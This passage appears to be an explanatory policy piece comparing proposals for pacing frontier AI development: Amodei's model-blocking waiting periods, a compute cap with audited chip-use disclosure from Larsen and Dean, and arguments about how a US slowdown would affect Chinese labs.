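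Several remedies would make companies share the burden. Amodei wants a US law that requires waiting periods of 60 to 90 days and lets the government block the training or use of a model that is too dangerous. According to CyberScoop, he would rather block models until their safeguards are ready than limit the computing power for AI research, because blocking gives companies a reason to develop safer technology.

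The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on computing power. Under the proposal in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the figures. A cap would then shift computing from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid takeoff of AI by about a year. They consider a year too short to make AI safe and would use it to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

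*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less worth stealing. This is a reply to critics who object that China would catch up. How much Chinese companies would slow depends on how much distillation contributes to their progress, which is disputed, and Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years would need an agreement with China anyway.

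Amodei's approach would do more to encourage isolation, because a company with a secure network could get permission to train sooner. But officials would have to judge whether each network was secure enough, and specialists already disagree about how secure companies are now. A cap on computing is easier to audit and would slow careful and careless companies alike. It would give them time to build secure sites but wouldn't require them to, so lawmakers who choose a cap would need a separate security requirement with the same deadline for every company.
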